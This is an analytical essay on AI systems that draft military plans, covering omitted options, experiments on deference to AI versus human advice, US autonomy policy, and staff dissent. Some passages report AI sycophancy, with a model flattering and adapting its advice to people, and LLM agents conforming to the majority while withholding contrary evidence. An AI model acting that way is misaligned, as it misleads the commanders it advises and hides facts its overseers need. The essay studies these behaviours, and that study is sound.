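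AI could still influence the options under this arrangement. If the software had listed a constraint that wasn't in the division's order, and nobody had noticed, the planners might have ruled out a good plan before they started working on the map. They checked the output partly to catch such errors, but a missing fact is harder to spot than a wrong unit name.

### Overweighting an option and never seeing one

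In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes two ways AI can mislead a commander. The first is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, the commander sees several possible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. The second is what Talbert calls the triage trap, in which the system filters out the other targets beforehand and the commander only approves the one that is left.

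Scepticism can reduce automation bias but, as with a human staff, it does little about omission. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require systems to present competing explanations, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even when this takes longer.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system for a plan at an early stage. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players had all the information they needed to reject it, but they didn't notice the problem until about 30 minutes into the game, and one of them still objected that "the machine said it was okay".

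In the other exercise, student strategists worked on the American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and the AI didn't mention it either, because it appeared nowhere in the scenario or the students' papers. The lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf blame a basic inability of such models to reason beyond precedent, but they call their evidence anecdotal, and a single exercise with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, can't establish that. The students had left out Taiwan before the AI did, so the exercise shows an AI failing to correct a human omission rather than creating one.

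Talbert accepts that the underlying pressures existed before modern AI. His examples also come mostly from targeting, where a system may pick out a single building and the commander has only minutes to decide. A commander with a day to plan has more time to ask what is missing, but the distinction still applies to courses of action.

### The gap in US weapons policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current public version (Department of Defense, 2023) governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or presents commanders with ranked courses of action. They think such systems have escaped scrutiny because officials assume that a human who makes the final decision still exercises independent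 judgement.

Decision-support software is subject to some oversight. Congress has ordered a standard framework for assessing the military's AI models, and the Department of War has promised testing and operational evaluation for Agent Network. Neither measure specifies which options a commander must see.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly-fire incidents, including those involving systems that recommend targets (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December, so on the public record the gap remains.

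The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change".

CSIS wants to broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would probably still exclude a system that drafts three plans and waits for a commander to choose one, however much the system influenced the choice. The House proposal would cover such a system because it applies to planning itself.

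## Do people follow an AI's recommendation more than a person's?

Leaving the final decision to a human protects against bad advice only if that person is willing to reject it. A commander's willingness depends on the deference margin, which is how much better a rival plan must seem before the commander chooses it over the recommended one. If commanders give an AI a wider margin than they give their staff, the same recommendation can influence them more when it comes from the AI.

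Besides automation bias, people are prone to the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Either mistake can be fatal. In 2003, American Patriot missiles killed three people in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the accidents partly on faults in the automated identification system and partly on an established practice of defaulting to its automatic settings. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

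### Friend or enemy: the aircraft experiments

Both papers use the same experiment. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier and five harder rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the features hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. Both the AI and the human were described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

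Horowitz and Kahn ran the first version in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries and published it in a journal in 2024. Participants switched after 23% of recommendations and did not consistently favor the human or the AI. They switched more often for the human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing, perhaps because they expected an untrained person to make more mistakes than an untrained algorithm. A headquarters would often face a mixed case, with a staff the commander has known for months and a new AI system.

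Skill also affected how often people followed the AI. Those who got every practice round right switched after about 18% of its recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got every one wrong. But people followed a well-tested human analyst about 24% of the time, regardless of skill. If experienced commanders behave like the more skilled participants, they will discount a machine's advice more than a trusted officer's.

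People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI had the highest estimated switching rate, at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more deferential to an AI system.

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 took part. For comparison, the researchers picked out the 702 people in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These are the switching rates they give in the text of the paper:

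| Group | AI adviser | Human adviser | Well-tested adviser | Adviser still in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.085 | 0.046 |
| Matched public | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.114 |

The cadets treated AI and human advice almost alike, and the small difference was not statistically significant. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. On this evidence, a commander's deference to an AI drafter would depend largely on its reputation, which good test results or confident marketing could improve.

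The paper's tables give much higher overall switching rates than its text, 0.14 for the cadets and 0.23 for the public. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the public's rates for AI and human advice add up to 0.232, almost exactly the rate in the table. They therefore probably calculated the rates in the text by dividing the switches after each kind of advice by all the rounds with advice, instead of by the rounds with that kind. The cadets' two rates fit this explanation less well, adding up to 0.126 rather than 0.14. If it is right, cadets switched after about one recommendation in seven, whether it came from an AI or a person. The comparison between the two advisers hardly changes, because each gave about half of the advice.

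Those switching rates include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to switch. The researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right, so it should have contradicted the participant in about half of the rounds. Even if every switch followed a disagreement, cadets switched in only about 28% of disagreements, and the public in about 46%.

### How often people followed wrong advice

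To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right. For the rounds in which it was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

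The paper does not give matching figures for wrong advice from the human analyst. Both groups switched about as often on a person's advice as on an AI's, so the errors may reflect a general willingness to take advice rather than particular trust in AI.

The researchers also report that participants rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, with almost no difference between cadets and the public. They call this algorithm aversion, but the figure is probably too high. The totals are about as large as the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which people already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in their own judgement rather than because they distrusted the AI.

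It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets scored higher on knowledge of AI and were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right. The matched public got 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to want help. The cadets still did better after the researchers allowed for practice scores, trust in AI, background in AI, age and sex. But the public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025, so the two groups may have had different ideas of what an "AI algorithm" was.

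Another limitation is that the advice was right only about half the time. Real systems are more accurate, and accuracy encourages deference. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A commander who has received 50 good plans from an AI drafter may check the next one less carefully than the cadets checked a stranger's advice.

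### Soldiers making targeting and moral decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real operations than experiments on identifying aircraft, where there is a right answer and nobody is killed. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions with a detailed replica of an AI system used for targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that people commonly fear. Adding explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

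This suggests that commanders defer less to a machine than to a person when many civilian lives are at stake. It also suggests that an explanation alongside the recommendation can make them less resistant, and a language model can write a fluent explanation for a bad plan as well as a good one.

Soldiers may behave differently in war than in an experiment, where they know researchers are watching. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that many Israeli operators in Gaza trusted a targeting system called Lavender so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues believe that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. If so, some of the deference came from the rules rather than from the operators' psychology. A headquarters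 could create similar deference to AI-drafted plans, for example by requiring officers to justify departing from the AI's recommendation but not accepting it.

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot or a person who gave the same kind of support. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. Each cadet chose an option, read the adviser's recommendation to minimize total deaths, and chose again. Of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser, 20 changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. Both figures are close to 48%.

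With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. It also had no group that chose again without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the task resembles a choice between courses of action more closely than identifying aircraft does, because the options involved a trade-off between lives and no guide could give the right answer.

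The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimizing civilian deaths even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice the first time, 28 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 ended up with their original choice. Three months of working together had given the adviser considerable influence, but its recommendations often lost their effect once the cadet read an argument for the other side. An officer who argues the other side at a decision briefing could undo much of the influence of a machine's or a person's recommendation.

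### A donation with real money

People can also trust an AI much more than a person without doing what it recommends. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Of the 572 participants, 149 acted as advisers. The other 423 discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, discussed it with one of these advisers, or decided alone.

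People rated the AI 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness on average, against 4.4 for the human advisers, and rated its advice more convincing by a similar margin. Yet those who talked to the AI donated an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a person and £30.40 for those who had no advice. None of these differences in donations was statistically significant. The results rule out a very large effect on the average donation, but not one of a few pounds.

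The human advisers were rather weak competition for the AI. They wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525 and was much more likely to give reasons for its recommendation. They were also anonymous strangers with no stake in the result, whereas staff officers know the commander, have worked on the problem for days and may have to carry out the plan. The AI's lead in trust might therefore be much smaller in a headquarters. Only 64% of the people paired with a human believed they were talking to one, although the main results were the same among those who did.

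The AI also affirmed what people were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never challenged them outright. This is an example of sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is advising. The deference margin matters only when the adviser and the decision-maker disagree. The donations may have stayed about the same because people resisted the AI's influence, or because the AI hardly tried to change their minds.

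The model appeared to have a strong preference for donating. When the researchers asked it the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. But in the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

Maier and colleagues attribute this to the conversation itself. In their account, human advisers suggested amounts close to what the decision-makers had in mind because both came from the same population, while the model arrived at similar amounts by adapting its suggestions to the person it was talking to. The adviser role alone can't explain the change, because the model still chose £97 in those of the 20 trials that gave it that role. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying what people told the model.

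If the commander has already expressed a view, the model may adjust its advice to fit, and its own preference may have little effect. Drafting plans before the commander has said anything is more like the direct trials, in which the model's own preference appeared every time. Agreement might also make the commander less watchful. In the donation experiment, the more an adviser agreed with people, the less manipulative they thought it was, whether it was human or AI.

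### Studies in which people do follow AI advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a study of 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. The rate did not differ significantly between high-stakes and low-stakes advice.

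However, a control group that chatted with the model about hobbies also reported following its advice in 59.5% of cases. The 16-percentage-point difference is a better guide to the effect of asking for personal advice than the 75.6% figure. Both percentages are self-reported, and some participants may have followed advice to do what they already intended. The study had no human advisers, so it can't show whether people would have followed a person's advice less.

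Giving the model personal information about participants raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. A planning system with a record of a commander's past decisions might gain a similar small advantage, but so might a chief of staff who has worked with the commander for years.

Experiments that directly compared AI and human advice do not show that people generally prefer AI advice. Maier and colleagues summarize two of them. Leib and colleagues (2024) found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a human. Babin and Chauhan (2026) found that people playing economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it.

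The reasons given for advice also affect whether people follow it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a poor justification. Commanders may therefore reject AI-drafted options that are poorly justified. This is less reassuring if the AI justifies its options well, because in the donation experiment the AI gave reasons far more often than people did.

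### From one recommendation to a whole set of plans

None of these experiments tested an adviser that drafts the options. The aircraft was either friendly or hostile, a donation could be any amount up to £97, and the cadets with the robot saw all five ways of dividing the casualties. Because the adviser couldn't hide any of the possible answers, the experiments bear on how a commander responds to a recommendation, and hardly at all on what happens when an adviser leaves options out. Wilcox and Metcalf describe the effect of generative AI on human decision-making as "unexplored", and that still seems nearly true for AI-drafted sets of military plans.

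Kahn and colleagues note that their design let them measure how often people followed a wrong recommendation, but not how often people failed to act because the system had given no warning. A commander who never learns of a workable plan is in a similar position to the people who got no warning.

In the aircraft, donation and robot experiments, people who received advice had already made their own choice. Many commanders first see their options when the staff has nearly finished them, so they have no earlier choice to defend and may be easier to influence than the experiments suggest. We don't know whether this would increase the influence of an AI drafter more than that of a human staff.

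Checking a plan is also harder than checking advice about a picture of an aircraft. In the easier rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide to see whether the adviser was wrong. A commander can test a plan only against estimates of fuel, time and enemy strength, which the drafter may also have produced. If the staff presents AI-drafted plans as its own work, the commander may not know that a machine drafted them, and in that case algorithm aversion won't make the commander more cautious.

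Like the studies of defaults, these experiments show how many people changed their choice, but not how wide the deference margin was. To measure the margin, researchers could give officers the same sets of plans, tell half of the officers that a staff wrote them and the other half that an AI system did, and vary how far the best rival outscored the recommended plan. If half of each group rejected the recommendation once a rival led by 5 points for the staff and 8 points for the AI, the margin for the AI would be 3 points wider. The researchers could also leave the best plan out of some sets to see whether officers were more likely to ask the staff or the AI for another option.

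## What is lost when no staff argues over the options first?

In the experiments on advice, each participant had a single adviser. A commander with a human staff has many advisers, who have usually argued over the plans before the decision briefing. An AI drafter can produce the same briefing without that argument.

### How disagreement limits steering

Richards and Arrington explain that no commander can absorb everything relevant to a decision, so each section of a staff holds part of it. The intelligence section tracks the enemy's reserves. Logistics officers know how much fuel a flanking march would burn, the fires section plans artillery and air strikes, and the lawyers judge whether those strikes are legal. The sections also have different interests. If the operations officer favours an ambitious advance, the logistics officers have a reason to object, because they would have to supply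 it.

In an American headquarters, a section that disagrees with a staff paper can refuse to concur, which puts the objection in writing and requires the drafter to answer it. Some officers can also bypass the drafter. The senior lawyer has direct access to the commander, and subordinate commanders often say what they think of a plan their own troops must carry out.

An officer who knows of a workable plan that the drafter left out can have it added to the options, and one who knows that a fuel estimate is wrong can correct the analysis. Both changes make the commander harder to steer, although neither affects the deference margin.

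Suppose *n* officers know of a plan omitted from the options, and each has an independent chance *q* of telling the commander. The probability that the commander never hears of it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With five officers and a 20% chance each, that probability is 33%. If one AI model does all five jobs and has a single 20% chance of mentioning the plan, it rises to 80%. But if the officers are so reluctant to speak that each has only a 5% chance, it is already 77% with the human staff, and replacing them loses very little. These numbers are invented, but they show that the loss depends on how often officers speak up and whether an AI system's different roles are independent.

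### Cartwright's plan for Afghanistan

In the autumn of 2009, President Obama was deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, had asked for 40,000. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that so many would achieve what supporters of the request promised. According to Woodward's *Obama's Wars*, Cartwright took a smaller plan to Antony Blinken, an adviser to Vice President Biden. It called for 10,000 special forces troops to hunt the Taliban and 10,000 trainers for the Afghan army. Blinken wrote a memo for Biden, who showed it to Obama.

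Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman and Cartwright's superior, did not want the White House to discuss the plan. "We're not providing that," he told Cartwright, who answered that he was not "in the business of withholding options". The law supported Cartwright, because members of the Joint Chiefs may give the president independent advice and the chairman must submit it along with his own. When Obama heard about the plan, he told Mullen and the defence secretary, Robert Gates, that he wanted to see it.

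Mullen could still influence how officials assessed Cartwright's plan for 20,000 troops. On 14 October he led a four-hour war game meant to test both it and the larger request. Douglas Lute, an adviser on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, had urged colleagues to boycott the game as a sham designed to support the larger request. The game had no opposing team, and Mullen asked the participants a series of questions. He and General David Petraeus thought 20,000 troops would not be enough, while Cartwright thought the game showed that his plan was still viable. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, who had suggested the exercise, asked when the next one would be and realized that Mullen and Petraeus did not intend to hold one. In December, Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops.

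Woodward relied on documents and interviews with senior officials, and Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Obama's Wars* cautions that the book is not a comprehensive account. The exchange with Mullen makes Cartwright look good, and readers can't tell who described it to Woodward. If it is accurate, one well-placed officer was enough to bring forward an option that the country's most senior officer had left out. But Cartwright needed the expertise to work out a plan, a legal right to disagree and someone in the White House who wanted to listen.

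### Do rival experts make leaders defer less?

Obama sent a number of troops halfway between McChrystal's request and Cartwright's plan, but he approved the generals' strategy of protecting the Afghan population, as Small Wars Journal noted. Friend and Weiner (2022), in *Principals with Agency*, found similar outcomes in other areas of policy. They asked whether civilian leaders defer to the military because those leaders have nobody else to consult.

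This was nearly true in their first case, on special operations forces. The Reagan and George W. Bush administrations had few other sources of expertise, and both came to accept the special operators' view of their role. On cyber operations, though, presidents could draw on civilian agencies and the technology industry. The White House had long preferred to use cyber capabilities for defence, but under Obama it adopted the military's preference for also using them to attack.

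The third case, nuclear weapons, includes an attempt to stop the military from controlling the options. NSC staff were unhappy with the Afghanistan review, in which only one of the military's options looked suitable, so when they reviewed nuclear targeting in 2011, they chose specific numbers of weapons themselves and asked the military what each would mean for its targets. The analysis eventually showed that the United States could cover every necessary target with fewer warheads than its treaty with Russia allowed. Military leaders still refused to endorse cuts publicly unless Russia made them too, and Obama did not reduce the arsenal further.

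Friend and Weiner conclude that leaders choose to defer to the military, most likely because opposing it is politically damaging. Woodward similarly reports that Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, told colleagues during the Afghanistan review that no Democratic president could go against military advice, especially after asking for it. Rival experts can reveal a missing plan or an honest estimate, but a leader's deference margin may still be wide enough that they choose the recommended plan. By the same reasoning, a second AI drafter could give a commander a better plan without changing the decision.

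However, the military got its way in all three cases, so the cases can't show how often rival expertise changes a decision. Obama's nuclear proposals also faced opposition from allies and members of his own cabinet. A brigade commander doesn't have to worry about voters, so a strong objection from the logistics section may carry more weight in a brigade headquarters than civilian experts did in the White House.

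### Staffs that keep quiet

Human staffs often fail to argue when they should. In *Ensuring Effective Military Voice*, Rapp (2016), then a major general in charge of the US Army War College, blamed a military culture that values obedience and teamwork above candour. He also thought the military's can-do attitude makes it hard for officers to say that something is impossible, or even that they are unsure. Some officers also worry about their careers.

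His main example is from July 1965, when President Johnson challenged General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to agree to his plan for Vietnam. Wheeler nodded, although everyone in the room knew he opposed it. The army's chief of staff, General Harold K. Johnson, had also kept his doubts to himself, believing he could do more good by staying in his post. He later called this a "lapse in moral courage".

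A milder case occurred during the Afghanistan review. Obama had asked Petraeus what they could learn from Iraq about reconciliation with insurgents, and Petraeus handed out a memo at a meeting. Mullen, who had not seen it, passed Petraeus a note. According to Woodward, Petraeus then asked for all the copies back and gave the briefing aloud.

Groups also pool information badly when no member outranks another. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members knew four of them, and each member privately knew two more. They had to combine what they knew to be sure of finding the best candidate. Of the 46 groups that worked without help, only 15 agreed on the right person. On average they mentioned 1.7 of the six private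 facts about that candidate.

Like these strangers, a staff's sections hold different pieces of information, but they have more time and must report what they know. Rapp's evidence is mostly historical cases and earlier research on group behaviour, and it doesn't show how often a typical staff officer stays silent. If officers often stay silent, less is lost by removing the staff's argument than an organization chart would suggest.

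### One model playing every section

An AI system can imitate a staff by writing a discussion among several officers. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played a wargame in 48 teams, advising the president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the same game. In most runs, a single model wrote the whole discussion for a team of six.

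The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion didn't help. The researchers also described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, and found no statistically significant difference in the teams' choices.

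GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date. GPT-4 already produced better dialogue than GPT-3.5, and the researchers expected later models to improve further. But the final choices looked more convincing than the discussions. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions roughly as often as the experts did. A commander who saw only the recommendations might not notice that nobody had seriously argued about them.

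Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a more recent imitation staff, a set of AI agents that two students built to compete with 14 classmates. One agent listed tasks, constraints and risks, while another analysed the enemy and the terrain. A third, modelled on an executive officer, merged their work and proposed the criteria for comparing courses of action. A fourth, which had no access to the original orders, turned the results into a briefing.

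Work passed from one agent to the next, and the article describes no step at which an agent could object. If the first agent missed a constraint, the fourth had no way to find out. The AI briefing lacked some elements, including risk assessments, because of gaps in the students' instructions. The article notes critics' concern that a coherent AI product can hide trade-offs that a human staff would bring out "through friction and debate". It responds that people should check the output with the same scepticism they apply to any staff recommendation. That could work, but in this experiment two people would have had to spot problems that a group of 14 might have raised in debate.

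### Do separate agents disagree?

Developers can also run several agents separately, give them different information and let them discuss it. Wan, Wu and colleagues did this with ethical dilemmas and news stories in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026). Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After three rounds of discussion, between 22% and 72% of the most important facts had disappeared from the agents' answers, depending on the model and the set-up.

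Much of this loss came from the discussion. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the important facts when they talked to each other, but only 19% when they went through three rounds without contact. The facts that survived tended to be more general. In a headquarters, "the route is difficult" might survive while "the bridge can't carry tanks" is lost.

The agents' positions also converged, often on the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The majority's position matched that answer in 59% to 76% of cases, whereas random answers to yes-or-no questions would match about half the time. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but did little to preserve the facts. Teams with models from three companies kept 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for teams of three OpenAI models. However, models from different companies can still have similar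 leanings.

The missing facts sometimes affected the result. Wan and colleagues gave a group of agents cases that a single model had judged correctly when it had all the facts, and the group got 19% of them wrong. A shorter answer isn't always worse, though, and a planning system could keep the missing facts in a database. A human staff has to divide up information because nobody can read everything, but an AI system often doesn't, and dividing it among simulated staff sections may make the analysis worse.

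Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a few agents with the right answer can win over a team that is mostly wrong. Their model uses three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly gives the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often an agent that has gone along in public also gives the majority's answer in a private query.
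- *γ* (gamma) is how strongly open dissent moves agents towards the right answer, after subtracting the moves towards the wrong one.

When almost everyone is wrong, each round of discussion multiplies the size of the correct minority by about 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*, where *c* is how often dissenting agents go along with the majority. The minority grows only if *c* is below *γ* / (*γ* + *a*). For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the team can recover if *c* is below about 0.55. If *a* rises to 0.9, that limit drops to 0.4.

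The researchers tested nine language models on a task similar to the one with the job candidates. Agents went along with the majority less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion. Models that reason before answering were more willing to dissent in public, but they adopted the majority's answer in private so readily that they stayed above the limit under every instruction. They also tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. Discussion helped more when the researchers turned reasoning off. But the agents could post only a recommendation and one clue per round, so they had little chance to persuade each other.

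Rapp expects that changing the culture of an officer corps will be very difficult. A headquarters that uses AI agents has an easier option, because a developer can make them more or less willing to dissent by changing a line of instructions, which the commander may never see.

Larger models may also be better at resisting pressure. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports how often models adopted a wrong answer in a group with seven other agents. The largest models tested did so 7.1% of the time when no other agent sided with them and 0.2% of the time when five did. The smallest did so 27.8% of the time when no other agent sided with them, and mostly kept conforming until the wrong answer was close to losing its majority. But resisting pressure doesn't create a variety of views, because five copies of one model could all resist it and still omit the same plan.

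### Devil's advocates, human and machine

If agents don't disagree on their own, a headquarters can order one of them to argue against the plan. Staffs and boards have long assigned people to be devil's advocates, and psychologists have tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others shared their preference for a low award. In some groups, another person argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases, but the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

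In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed and found that sincere dissent worked better than three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to agree with the assigned position. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that people can't really argue with someone who is only pretending. A sincere challenge to a unanimous majority can free others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong.

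Calling a dissenter the devil's advocate can also weaken a real objection. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed expanding the Vietnam War in 1965, and President Johnson let him keep saying so. Rapp writes that nearly everyone in Johnson's inner circle came to see Ball as the devil's advocate, which made it easier for them to keep agreeing with the president.

Results so far with AI systems told to object are encouraging, although people might dismiss them for the same reason as any other assigned dissenter. In the experiment with the job candidates, Córdova and colleagues gave some groups an AI facilitator that summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for another candidate when agreement came too quickly. The facilitator wasn't given any of the candidates' ratings. The share of groups that agreed on the right person rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

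We can't tell how much of this came from the devil's advocate, because the facilitator did all three jobs. Some of the improvement may also have come from helping people to agree, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. But groups with a shared facilitator also mentioned more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7.

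Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a military hierarchy in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, which studied 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI system posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. In another version, juniors could also send their objections privately to the system, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Hiding who had objected was meant to protect them, but it also kept the seniors from knowing that a colleague held that view.

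In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone. Another saw no point in the extra effort if the outcome would be the same. An AI critic might therefore be most useful for encouraging officers who already have doubts, but only if officers still take part in the discussion.

None of these studies tested whether a devil's advocate can find a plan missing from the options. The groups choosing among three job candidates could see all three, so the AI only had to argue for one they were neglecting. A critic that attacks the recommended plan may expose a bad estimate but still leave the commander without a better plan.

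Another method, dialectical inquiry, sets a plan against a counter-plan built on opposing assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared it with devil's advocacy in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. But a counter-plan is closer to what Cartwright did in 2009, when he gave the White House a different plan with its own troop numbers.

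## What happens when one model's preferences shape every set of options?

Armies fight through many headquarters at once, and their human staffs have different preferences. One brigade's planner may favour night attacks, while the planner in the neighbouring brigade distrusts them. If the same AI model drafts the options for both brigades, its preferences will appear in both sets. This is a shared bias, the same leaning in many option sets, caused by their common source.

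The US military already gives many people access to the same few models. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, all 3 million of its personnel can use Google's Gemini to build AI assistants without writing code, and can share them with their teams.

### Scattered biases and a shared one

In a hypothetical example, 100 headquarters each choose between an aggressive plan and a cautious one. A drafter's bias is the number of points by which its analysis overrates the aggressive plan. Some human staffs overrate it and others underrate it, with independent biases that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard deviation of the average across 100 staffs is 5 divided by the square root of 100, so the average is typically off by only 0.5 points.

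If one model with a bias of 2 points drafts all the options, the average bias is 2 points however many headquarters use the model.

About seven in ten commanders would get a fairer analysis from the model than from their own staff. The harm appears only when their choices are added together. Suppose the true values of the plans vary around the same average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each commander picks the plan that looks better. About 56 of the 100 would choose the aggressive plan with the model, compared with about 50 without any bias. The commanders who changed their minds each lose less than 2 points, so none of them has much reason to complain. But the six extra attacks draw on the same supply of ammunition, transport and hospital beds, and the enemy may take them for a deliberate escalation.

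Scattered biases do more damage when each headquarters suffers only from its own mistakes. If the damage grows with the square of the error, because small misjudgements are harmless and large ones disastrous, the human staffs' biases do an average of 25 units of damage each, and the model's bias does 4. A single model might therefore improve separate small actions but be dangerous where the effects of many decisions add up.

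The comparison so far is unfair to the model, because human staffs share biases too. Officers in one army follow the same doctrine, attend the same staff colleges and study the same wars. If the biases of any two staffs have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average bias is

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of one staff's bias and *N* is the number of headquarters. Adding headquarters shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The square root of the variance shows how far off the average typically is. For 100 staffs with a standard deviation of 5, it comes to:

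| Correlation between staffs | Typical error of the average, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 |

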